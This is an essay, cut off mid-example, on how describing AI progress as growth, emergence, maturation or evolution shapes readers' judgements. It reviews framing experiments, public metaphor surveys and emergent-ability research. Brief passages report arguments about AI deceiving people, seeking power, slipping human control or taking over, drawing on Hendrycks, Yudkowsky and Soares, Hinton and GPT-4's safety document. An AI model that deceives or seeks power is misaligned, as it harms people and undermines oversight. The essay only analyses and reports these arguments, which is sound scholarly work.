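# How describing AI progress as growth, emergence or maturation affects judgements of its capabilities

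## What the descriptions imply and how wording can change a judgement

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its progress in the language of living things, saying that capabilities grow, new abilities emerge, models evolve from one generation to the next, and the technology leaves its infancy. Other writers use the language of engineering, in which companies build, train and upgrade their systems. A capability is something an AI system can do, and researchers usually measure it by the system's score on a set of test tasks. Most people never see those scores and form their view of AI from descriptions, so the choice of description may affect how capable they think the systems are and how they expect them to change. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the way someone describes or asks about a thing changes people's judgement of it, although the facts stay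 the same.

Suppose a company's AI model solves 20 of 100 mathematics problems in January, and the model that replaces it in December solves 60 of them. A journalist could write that the models' mathematical ability grew, that mathematical reasoning emerged, that the models' reasoning matured, or that the company's engineers built a model that reasons better. All four descriptions fit the two scores, but the scores don't show how the ability changed between January and December or what will happen afterwards.

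Readers are likely to fill that gap from the verb. "Grew" suggests that something within the models drives the change and that it will continue unless something stops it. "Emerged" suggests that the ability was absent and then suddenly appeared, perhaps surprising the people who made the model. "Matured" can suggest a known stage on the way to adulthood, after which development slows. "Built" suggests that people decided to do this and could have decided otherwise. Such inferences are entailments of the description, just as talk of a child entails a future adult. The entailments of five common descriptions are roughly as follows.

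| Description | Speed | Smoothness | Predictability | Cause | Human control | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Steady, or faster as size increases | Continuous | Fair, since past growth is a guide | Internal, with outside nourishment | Feeding or starving the process | Continuation, with no obvious limit |
| Emergence | Sudden | A jump from absence to presence | Low | Interaction of many parts | Weak | Open, with further surprises |
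| Maturation | Quick at first, slower with age | Known stages in a fixed order | High | An inner programme, plus upbringing | Guidance early on, less later | Adulthood, where ability levels off |
| Evolution | Slow, over many generations | Small steps | Low for any particular result | Selection among variants, without a designer | Indirect, through the environment | None fixed; a successor may take over |
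| Construction | Set by budget and effort | Stepwise, version by version | High, because there is a plan | Engineers' decisions | Strong | A finished product |

These entries are based on the everyday meanings of the words. They are hypotheses about what readers infer, and testing them requires experiments. Some of the words also suggest more than one forecast. A reader who hears that AI capabilities are growing could think of a child's height, which stops increasing in the late teens, or of a bank balance at compound interest, which grows by a larger amount each year. Maturation can also mean different things. If the comparison is with a human adult, saying that AI is "in its infancy" implies that it is far below human ability and will one day reach it. In industry, a mature technology is one whose improvement has slowed.

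In *Emergence*, the physicist Ross McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has but its individual parts lack, as a piece of gold is shiny though a gold atom is not. His definition does not require the property to appear suddenly or unpredictably, and he notes that nobody has established whether either condition is necessary or sufficient for novelty. The density of a gas changes suddenly when it condenses, yet on his account gas and liquid differ only in degree. Glasses, and certain magnetic materials called spin ices, gain novel properties gradually as they cool. A reader who takes "emerged" to mean "appeared overnight" is therefore adding something to the physicist's concept. McKenzie gives more support to the association with weak control, writing that large systems of interacting parts, such as those behind epidemics and economic instability, often have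 properties that people do not anticipate and that are hard to control. Since 2022, AI researchers have used "emergent ability" more narrowly, for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and they dispute how suddenly such abilities appear.

Describing AI as something built also affects how people judge it. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies for AI, including an organism, an evolutionary process, humanity's "mind children" and the next evolutionary stage. It also covers the AI system as a product. Regulators who adopt that analogy tend to turn to product safety law, which the Institute warns can miss risks that arise during development, before there is a product to inspect. The Institute holds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems too generous about what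 a metaphor can imply. If "emerged" leads a reader to believe that scores jumped when they rose a little every month, the reader has a false belief, even if the metaphor is useful in other ways.

### Three kinds of framing

Framing studies use several different manipulations, and results from one do not necessarily apply to another. In equivalence framing, researchers present logically identical information in different words or numbers. For example, people rate ground beef more favourably when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". An AI equivalent would be to describe the same model as solving 60 per cent of problems or as failing on 40 per cent.

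Emphasis framing stresses some true aspects of a subject over others, so the content differs as well as the wording. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) quotes the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 description of framing as selection and salience. In one experiment it reviews, college students read a news report about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at their university. The headline and a few further sentences presented the rally as a test of free speech for half of the students and as a threat to public safety for the other half. Students who read the free-speech version were more tolerant of Klan rallies and speeches, though neither version was false. A reporter also uses emphasis framing when they dwell on the 40 additional problems an AI model now solves and leave out the extra computing power the company paid for.

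Metaphorical framing describes one thing in terms of another. Flusberg and colleagues explain how it works as an ordinary part of understanding language. If someone says that Isabel went to a restaurant, ordered a burger and sent it back, listeners assume that she saw a menu and would receive a bill, although the speaker mentioned neither. They would not assume this if she had gone to a friend's barbecue. Listeners build a mental model of the situation from what they already know about restaurants or barbecues, and they reason from that model. A metaphor lets them apply familiar knowledge in the same way to a subject they know less well. Calling AI "adolescent", for example, lets someone who has never read a machine learning paper use what they know about children to think about AI.

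The descriptions in the table mostly belong to this last kind, usually with some emphasis framing mixed in. They are not equivalence frames, because "the ability grew" and "the ability emerged" do not imply one another. The second at least suggests that the ability was previously absent. This difference matters when deciding whether a person who responds to the wording has made a mistake.

### The disease problem

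The standard case for calling framing effects mistakes comes from an experiment on equivalence framing. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students had to choose between two programmes. They read that under Programme A "200 people will be saved", while Programme B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A.

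A second group, of 155, read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of deaths. Under Programme C "400 people will die", while under Programme D there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain outcome, and 78 per cent chose the gamble.

Saving 200 out of 600 people means losing 400, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The certain and risky options also have the same average outcome, because a one-third chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average. Changing only the wording cut support for the certain option from 72 to 22 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

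They explained it with prospect theory, their account of choice under risk. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. A square root roughly approximates this pattern, leaving aside the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities. In the first wording, the reference point is 600 deaths. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or about 8.2, so the certain option looks better. In the second wording, the reference point is no deaths. A certain loss of 400 is then worth −√400, or −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so the gamble looks less bad.

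Medical choices show a similar pattern. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that respondents were more likely to choose surgery over radiation therapy when they were given the probability of living rather than the probability of dying.

### When a shift in judgement is an error

Tversky and Kahneman took the reversal as evidence of inconsistency. They argued that rational choice requires preferences not to reverse when only the frame changes. Many psychologists accepted this, and it seems hard to deny that two descriptions of the same programme should lead to the same decision.

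Two other psychologists, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, object that a participant in an experiment receives a sentence from a speaker who could have worded it differently, and that the choice of wording may itself be informative. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they therefore replace logical equivalence with a stricter standard, information equivalence. Two wordings meet it only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Otherwise, the wording leaks information.

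If speakers are more likely to use wording A when some background condition C that matters to the listener holds than when it does not, then C is more probable after the listener hears A than after she hears the alternative, B. *Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes an experiment that tested whether speakers behave this way. Participants rolled a six-sided die six times and then described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. When black and white had each come up three times, 83 per cent of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36 per cent of those whose die was mostly black. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

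Those percentages can be used to calculate how much a listener could learn from the speaker's wording. Suppose she does not know which die the speaker rolled and thinks the two equally likely. If she hears "black three times out of six", she should put the probability that black was the rare colour at 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70 per cent. If she hears "white three times out of six", she should put it at 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21 per cent. She would therefore be wrong to respond to the two reports identically, even though they are logically equivalent.

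Listeners seem to pick up such cues. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants had one full glass of water and one empty glass. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Participants chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. Follow-up questionnaires indicated that they had not guessed the experiment's purpose.

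It is less clear that leakage explains the disease problem. When Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programmes and asked them to pass it on to a committee, 81 per cent of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, against 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording of the certain option can reveal what the speaker favours. But whatever they preferred, participants tended to mention both the saved and the dead when describing the gamble, unlike the original problem, and Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leakage is important there. Flusberg and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, Programme C implies more deaths than Programme A. One researcher supported this explanation by finding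 that the effect vanished when he added the word "exactly", but later studies have produced conflicting evidence.

A listener can reasonably draw a conclusion about AI from the word used to describe it if speakers use that word more often when the conclusion is true. If researchers say that an ability "emerged" mainly after seeing a score jump, a listener who hears the word has good reason to infer a jump, but she has no such reason if headline writers use it for every improvement. She usually cannot tell which kind of speaker she is hearing, and careless speakers may pick up the word from careful ones. In experiments, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the facts, but participants have no reason to suspect this. Someone who infers a jump from "emerged" may therefore be applying a rule that is sound outside the experiment. A shift in judgement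 in such a study shows that the wording had an influence, but showing that the influence was irrational requires separate evidence about how speakers normally use the word.

People can also notice an implication and reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (*How syntax promotes stereotypes*, 2026) studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which literally states an equality but makes boys the standard of comparison. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, those who did better on a separate test of inferring what a speaker believes were more likely to judge the standard group more able. This correlation does not prove that the inference caused the judgement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only careless readers respond to framing.

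In the first experiment, most participants later cited one of the comparison sentences as an influence on their answer, and the effect was much smaller among them. Of these participants, 51 per cent named boys as naturally more skilled after reading the version with boys as the standard, against 29 per cent after the reverse version. Among the rest, the figures were 77 and 35 per cent. When the sentences compared groups without a stereotype about mathematics, the effect was no smaller among participants who cited them. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily accept what they infer. A reader who already distrusts talk of AI as a growing child may discount it in the same way.

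### Four outcomes

Even when a framing effect is well established, the question of what changed remains. Studies of AI descriptions can measure at least four things, which researchers often treat as one under a heading such as "attitudes to AI".

One such judgement is of present capability, such as how many of 100 new mathematics problems the December model would solve. Wording can in principle alter even a factual estimate like this. In a well-known eyewitness experiment that Flusberg and colleagues review, people who had watched films of car accidents estimated the speed at 40.8 miles per hour on average when the verb in the question was "smashed", and at 31.8 when it was "contacted". Other researchers have not consistently replicated the finding, and the verb may have affected what people reported more than what they remembered.

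The descriptions in the table differ most in the expected trajectory, which is the course someone expects capabilities to take, including how quickly and smoothly they improve and where they stop. A reader who accepts the score of 60 could still draw quite different conclusions about next year's score from "grew" than from "matured".

The wording may also affect judgements about whether the company could have prevented or redirected the change, and who should answer for the harm if the model makes a serious error. Unlike "emerged", "built" implies that someone made the change happen. A reader might therefore hold the company more responsible for a capability described as "built", even if their estimate of what the model can do stays the same.

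Policy support, such as whether people think a government should require tests before a company releases a model, is the judgement least tied to facts. Researchers have measured something similar for other subjects, for example by describing crime as a beast or a virus and asking people for remedies. Support can change without a change in factual beliefs. In the experiment on the Klan rally, the framing worked by changing how much importance students attached to free speech and public order, without new information about the rally. A change in people's answers about policy may also not change their behaviour. One study of the 2008 United States presidential election found a turnout of 95.5 per cent among people who were asked survey questions about being "a voter", against 81.8 per cent among those who were asked about voting, but later attempts to replicate this effect on turnout failed.

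The four outcomes can move in opposite directions. Calling an AI system mature may raise a reader's confidence in what it can do today but lower her expectation of further progress. If a researcher averages the two answers into a single score for how impressive AI seems, the changes may cancel out, and the wording will seem to have had no effect.

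## Who describes AI as growing, emerging or maturing, and why

The comparison between a computer and a child is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing ended *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with a plan for making a machine that could pass as human in typed conversation. He thought programming an adult mind directly would take too much work, so he proposed programming something more like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that programmers would need to write only a small part of what the machine needed and teaching would supply the rest. One consequence, he wrote, was that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, though he might predict some of its behaviour. AI developers still raise this point.

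Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used childhood to measure AI progress in *Situational Awareness* (2024), whereas Turing had used it as a way to build a machine. Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's language models to schoolchildren: GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to a primary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a bright high-school student. He thought another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was likely by 2027. He granted that the comparison was flawed. Taken literally, it means that the models aged about thirteen years in four, and another thirteen years would produce a person of about thirty, who need not be much cleverer than a good student of seventeen. Aschenbrenner expected a much larger gain, so maturation as he uses it does not level off at adulthood. He based his forecast on trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and used the school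 ages to make past progress vivid.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, focuses more on what AI will grow into. In a CBS interview in April 2025, he compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be very sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up. People know that a cub will become stronger than its owner, but not how it will behave. A listener who accepts the comparison therefore also accepts a forecast about AI's capability, although Hinton offers it as a point about danger. At a conference that August, he reversed the roles and compared people to infants. He suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby controlling its mother was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

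The best-known recent use of the maturation image is also about people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In the passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed on the day of publication, he writes that humanity is entering "a rite of passage" and doubts whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power it is about to receive. A reader who sees only the title will probably suppose that AI is the adolescent. Amodei took the image from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who presented human history as a story of growing up and the present as its adolescence. Danco (2026), in *Gift Culture and the Intelligence Threshold*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also understood the image as being about humanity, and compared the transition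 to growing up, buying a home or becoming a parent. Amodei described AI's capabilities in other terms, writing that there had been a "smooth, unyielding increase" behind the public's swings between excitement and disappointment.

A count of articles that mention AI and "adolescence" would mix claims that machines are adolescent with claims that the people who use them are. These claims also suggest different remedies, since an adolescent machine may need a firmer upbringing, but an adolescent humanity needs better institutions whatever the machine is like.

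### "Grown" rather than built

Amodei has described AI systems themselves as growing. At an event in early 2025, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that "we grow them more than we build them" and that the models are "like a child's brain developing". He concluded that they are hard to control and to make reliable. He later added that nobody can guarantee that a given person or model is logically incapable of some kind of bad behaviour. His comparison relies on how little parents can know about what a particular child will do, much more than on the fixed order in which children learn to walk and talk, which might suggest that models are highly predictable.

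In the same year, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* credited the phrase to Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the inner workings of neural networks. The essay compares training a model with growing a plant or a bacterial colony, and a footnote explains the comparison in more detail than most people who repeat it do. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly how the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, a developer chooses the model's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's cognitive mechanisms form from these ingredients.

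The phrase reached a wider public through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". On the companion web page of the same name, they accept that a modern AI is code running on a computer, but reject the idea that it is just another machine and hold that it violates assumptions people normally make about human inventions. In the book they compare engineers with parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour.

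These writers are pointing to a real feature of how developers make language models, and it is possible to describe it without any metaphor. Engineers lay out billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, in a fixed arrangement. A program then feeds text through the model and measures how badly it predicts each next word. For every weight, the program calculates the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then applies one rule:

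new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the slope for some weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. The program repeats this over trillions of words, for months. The engineers choose the arrangement, the text, the measure of error and the step size, but nobody chooses the final value of any weight. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they produce together.

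The case for "grown" is strong on this point. Someone who hears that a company "built" a model that gives dangerous advice may picture an employee writing the advice into it, and "grown" corrects that picture. Research into the models' inner workings gives some idea of how much is not yet understood. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features, meaning combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had identified about 3 per cent at most.

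"Grown" describes the training of a single model over some months, but it is less helpful for describing progress from one model to the next. AI capabilities develop across many models over years, and between models people decide to buy chips, hire researchers and start another training run. A plant in good soil keeps growing if people leave it alone, but a finished model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Even if it is fair to say that each model is grown, it is therefore doubtful that AI is growing by itself.

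In the CFR talk, Amodei called the behaviour of individual models unpredictable but treated the trend across models as more predictable. He described how he and his colleagues had measured trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and forecast that the trends would hold at $10 billion, at least a million times as much. He was 70 or 80 per cent confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within a few years. These views are consistent, just as a gardener can be fairly sure how tall a sunflower will get without knowing where each leaf will be. But a listener can't tell from the word "grown" alone whether the speaker means an individual model or the trend across models.

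### What the words leave out

Critics of biological language say that it hides the people who make decisions. In his review of AI analogies for LawAI, Matthijs Maas records the same complaint about "black box". The term usefully draws attention to a system's opacity, but it can also play down the human decisions and value judgements behind the system and make it seem a single thing that nobody can understand or alter. He compares this with internet policy, where the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed that "World Wide Web" suggests a structure that formed organically and is presumably beyond regulation, whereas "Information Superhighway" suggests public funding and federal rules.

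"Grown" carries the same risk, and Amodei's own essay describes work that the word leaves out. Anthropic's researchers amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In another exercise, one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several others looked for it, and more than one found it. The company also trains its models on written principles, and Amodei told the CFR audience that it had delayed its first model by about six months because it was unsure of the safety properties. Most of this has no equivalent in gardening. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* called the remedy in his 2026 essay an engineering one, which seems fair. Amodei's footnote about the trellis shows that he hasn't forgotten the designers, but people who repeat the slogan seldom include the footnote.

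Kraus makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who use natural selection as a model of AI training. They argue that evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce but produced people who crave ice cream, so an AI trained to be helpful may also end up wanting something strange. Kraus replies that engineers can pause training, check its progress, try clever tests and make changes, whereas nobody could do this with evolution. AI developers also have to sell useful products and comply with the law, constraints that evolution lacked. The objection shows that the comparison leaves out engineers' ability to intervene, which matters because Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing about human control. It doesn't refute their conclusion, since engineers who can pause training may still fail to notice what is wrong with it.

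An older objection is that such words overstate what programs can do. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then took the name as evidence that the program understood something. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested calling the procedure something meaningless, such as G0034, and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood. In a 2026 article, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender took up his phrase and urged writers to replace humanlike descriptions of AI with more accurate names.

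McDermott's test also works on whole sentences. In the earlier example, two models solved 20 and then 60 mathematics problems. If a journalist writes that the models' reasoning matured, and an editor replaces "matured" with "G0034ed", what remains is a rise of 40 problems. Any belief that the models passed through a stage common to all such systems, or that they are nearing adulthood, came from the word "matured". "Grew" does rather better in the sentence "engineers grew this model", because it can refer to the rule for updating the weights. "Built" can mislead too, if it makes a reader think that someone planned each of the 40 extra answers.

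People with opposed aims describe AI as "grown", so the word doesn't settle which policy a speaker will support, and speakers' interests alone don't explain its use. Amodei concludes from the opacity of the models that companies and governments should put more work into understanding them. He favours light rules on disclosure and says of the technology that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from much the same premise that the world should stop trying to build superintelligence. A company might still like a description in which nobody quite decided anything, and metaphors can attract money and effort. Maas cites an argument that the phrase "computer on wheels" helped to sustain engineers' support for electric cars and investment in them after General Motors cancelled its EV1.

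### How "emergent" spread

The term "emergence" entered discussions of language models through research papers, with more than one meaning. In a 2021 Stanford University report on foundation models, Rishi Bommasani and many colleagues used it for behaviour that training brings about implicitly and that nobody explicitly constructs, which is close to "grown". In a 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the narrower sense of an ability that only larger models have. An ability that nobody designed and that improves a little with every increase in model size fits the first definition but not the second.

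In March 2023 OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 had a section on "risky emergent behaviors", which covered long-term planning and the pursuit of power. The following month the American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected them to have. Its example was a Google model that had learned Bengali, supposedly without training in the language. Critics soon pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM, apparently the model in question, listed Bengali among its training data. By then "emergent" had acquired a third meaning, roughly "mysterious to its makers", though in this case the skill seemed mysterious partly because of a failure to check the training data.

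Policy writers also adopted the word "emergent". According to Maas's review, describing AI as a complex adaptive system directs officials' attention to unpredictability, emergent effects and critical thresholds. An official who worries about thresholds because AI is called emergent may have no particular measurement in mind, such as test scores.

Even a careful writer can use "emergent" in different senses. Amodei's interpretability essay puts the word in quotation marks to describe mechanisms that nobody directly designed, but later refers to "unexpected emergent behaviors", which adds surprise to the meaning. His 2026 essay says that powerful AI can almost be said to "emerge spontaneously" from the right mix of data and computation. Here the word describes the technology as a whole, and it supports his claim that stopping or substantially slowing development is untenable. But someone has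 to gather the data and build the data centres, and the claim that competition will always lead someone to do so needs evidence about companies and governments.

It can be hard to tell who chose the word, as a more recent case shows. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws, one of which had survived 27 years of expert review. *Sandboxes and moats* (2026), a post on the science communication blog Making Science Public, explains that nobody designed the system to find such flaws and that the capabilities "emerged" from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The writer had asked Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, for help with the jargon, and credits it in brackets with the explanation. A reader would need to know how a language model selects the word "emerged", and whether it was repeating its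 developer, to infer anything from the choice.

The same post also argues that AI metaphors, unlike those in genetics, have nothing more literal behind them yet. A learner can discard a metaphor such as "the book of life" once she knows what a gene is. The argument seems right about what a trained model's weights do and why a model can find an old bug. It is too pessimistic about training, because the update rule describes training literally and fairly briefly.

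### Evolution as an argument

People often say that models "evolve" when they mean only that they change, but Turing drew a detailed analogy with evolution. He compared the structure of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He added that the experimenter should be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. The first use of the evolutionary analogy in the field thus already included Kraus's objection to it.

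In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Natural selection can happen without DNA, as long as individuals vary, traits are passed on and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers produce many versions, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful ones widely. He concludes that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power, even if no developer wants that outcome.

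Here the biological term is close to a literal claim, and a critic can dispute it by asking how strong the competition is and whether laws or customers would select for different traits. Hendrycks proposes ways to weaken the pressure, including institutions that encourage cooperation. Two other uses that Maas lists give no mechanism that anyone could check. Calling AI humanity's "mind children" suggests parental duties towards it, and calling it the next evolutionary stage suggests that a successor to humanity is coming.

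### What the public says

All of these are the words of people who write about AI for a living. The best evidence for the general public is *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), which asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. The researchers recruited them through the survey platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months, with samples close to the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. They blocked copying and pasting, discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, and ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

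A language model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program grouped answers with similar numbers. The researchers then merged the resulting 50 groups by hand into 20, which covered about nine in ten answers. The largest groups were "a tool" and "a brain" (10 per cent each), "a search engine" (9 per cent), and "an assistant" and "a robot" (8 per cent each).

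Growth and maturation metaphors were uncommon. "Child", which the researchers define as a developing child that can learn and grow, made up 4 per cent of answers (419). "Lifeform", which covers plants and ecosystems that spread and grow, perhaps beyond human control, made up 2 per cent (229). Together they made up about 5.5 per cent. The true share of growth language could be somewhat higher, because the researchers grouped answers by their main image. One person in the "computer" group called AI "a computerized evolution of the human mind", and one in the group for forces that shape the future wrote of "AI emerging". No group covers emergence or evolution as such.

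Child metaphors became more common over the period. The correlation between their monthly frequency and time was about 0.6, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise. It does not measure how large the rise was. Lifeform metaphors showed no reliable trend. The rise of "child" was part of a wider move towards human comparisons, since "teacher", "friend" and "assistant" also became more common while "computer" and "search engine" became less common.

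Cheng and colleagues scored the answers for how human-like, warm and competent they made AI seem. To measure human-likeness, they used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in a sentence such as "AI is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent. They measured warmth and competence by how close each metaphor was to lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Warmth rose by 41 per cent, but competence fell by 8 per cent while AI companies were releasing stronger models. People who describe AI in more human terms therefore do not necessarily credit it with more ability. Comparing AI to a child, for example, can make it seem human and likeable but not very competent.

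The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI tools accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this by 3 percentage points, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it by another 6. For willingness to adopt AI, the same two steps added 2 and 5 points. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. "Child" is not among the metaphors the researchers single out as strong predictors.

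*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Anton Ryazanov, Emily Öhman and Johanna Björklund, 2025) analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 English-language articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold. Articles gave more room to experts and political leaders and linked AI more closely with danger, and the human qualities they attributed to it changed. These results do not show how often journalists described AI as growing, maturing or emerging, so the 5.5 per cent from the American survey remains the nearest thing to a measure of how common such descriptions are.

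### Why usage cannot show influence

Cheng and colleagues state that their data cannot establish what caused the link between metaphors and trust, though they advise designers to take care with figurative language because it may affect users' behaviour. They surveyed different people each month, and each person only once. Someone who already trusts AI may choose a friendly comparison when a survey asks for one. Participants also wrote their metaphor before rating their trust, so writing it may have influenced the rating.

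A third factor can also produce the link between metaphor and trust, even if neither affects the other. For example, AI might have worked well for 100 people and badly for another 100. In the first group, 60 call it an assistant and 70 per cent trust it. In the second, 20 call it an assistant and 30 per cent trust it. Within each group, the share who trust AI is the same whatever they call it. Overall, 48 of the 80 people who call AI an assistant trust it (60 per cent), compared with 52 of the other 120 (43 per cent). This 17-point gap appears even though the metaphor has no effect on trust. Cheng and colleagues adjusted for how often people used AI tools, but not for how well the tools had worked for them.

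The survey also leaves a gap in the evidence on how people expect AI to develop, because its question was about how AI works. A participant who answered that AI is like a child because it "absorbs and learns from those around it" was describing how it learns, much as Turing was. That answer is consistent with expecting AI to grow up within two years or never.

The news data have the same weakness on a larger scale. The launch of ChatGPT gave journalists something new to write about, but it also let millions of readers try the system themselves. If readers' expectations of AI rose afterwards, the cause may have been the articles or the readers' own experience with ChatGPT.

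## What capability measurements say about sudden and steady progress

Whether "grew", "emerged" or "matured" misleads a reader depends on how AI abilities have changed. The two scores in the earlier example, 20 problems and then 60, are too few to show this, but researchers have longer records. They have tested families of models that differ mainly in size to see whether abilities appear suddenly as models get bigger. They have also estimated the length of the tasks that leading models released since 2019 can complete.

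### A jump in arithmetic

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used "emergent" only for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They measured size by the number of weights in a model or the amount of calculation used to train it, and plotted test scores for each ability against the amount of training calculation. For an emergent ability, the score stays close to what guessing would achieve until models reach a certain size, then climbs well above it.

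One of their graphs shows scores on a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored almost nothing until they reached 13 billion weights, and models in Google's LaMDA family until they reached 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives figures for three-digit addition alone. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. If the score had kept rising at the same rate per doubling in size as it did between 6 and 13 billion weights, the largest model would have scored about 32 per cent. But these figures include no model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so they can't show whether the score leapt at one size or climbed steadily across that range.

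The graphs compare models of different sizes, and a company could train a small and a large model in the same month. A jump on such a graph therefore doesn't show that an ability appeared suddenly over time, though a newspaper reader who hears that it "emerged" may well imagine so. Wei and colleagues' definition doesn't mention speed, but later writers have added it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly" when size or computing power crosses a threshold, and then reports that researchers dispute the suddenness.

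There is better evidence that such abilities are hard to predict. OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance once it had 540 billion weights, without the change of architecture they had proposed. The model size needed for an ability can also vary. PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

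### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. A language model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many tests give a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability

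p × p × … × p = p^L

Suppose that four models, each ten times the size of the last, have per-token accuracies of 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent, and that the test needs 20 correct tokens.

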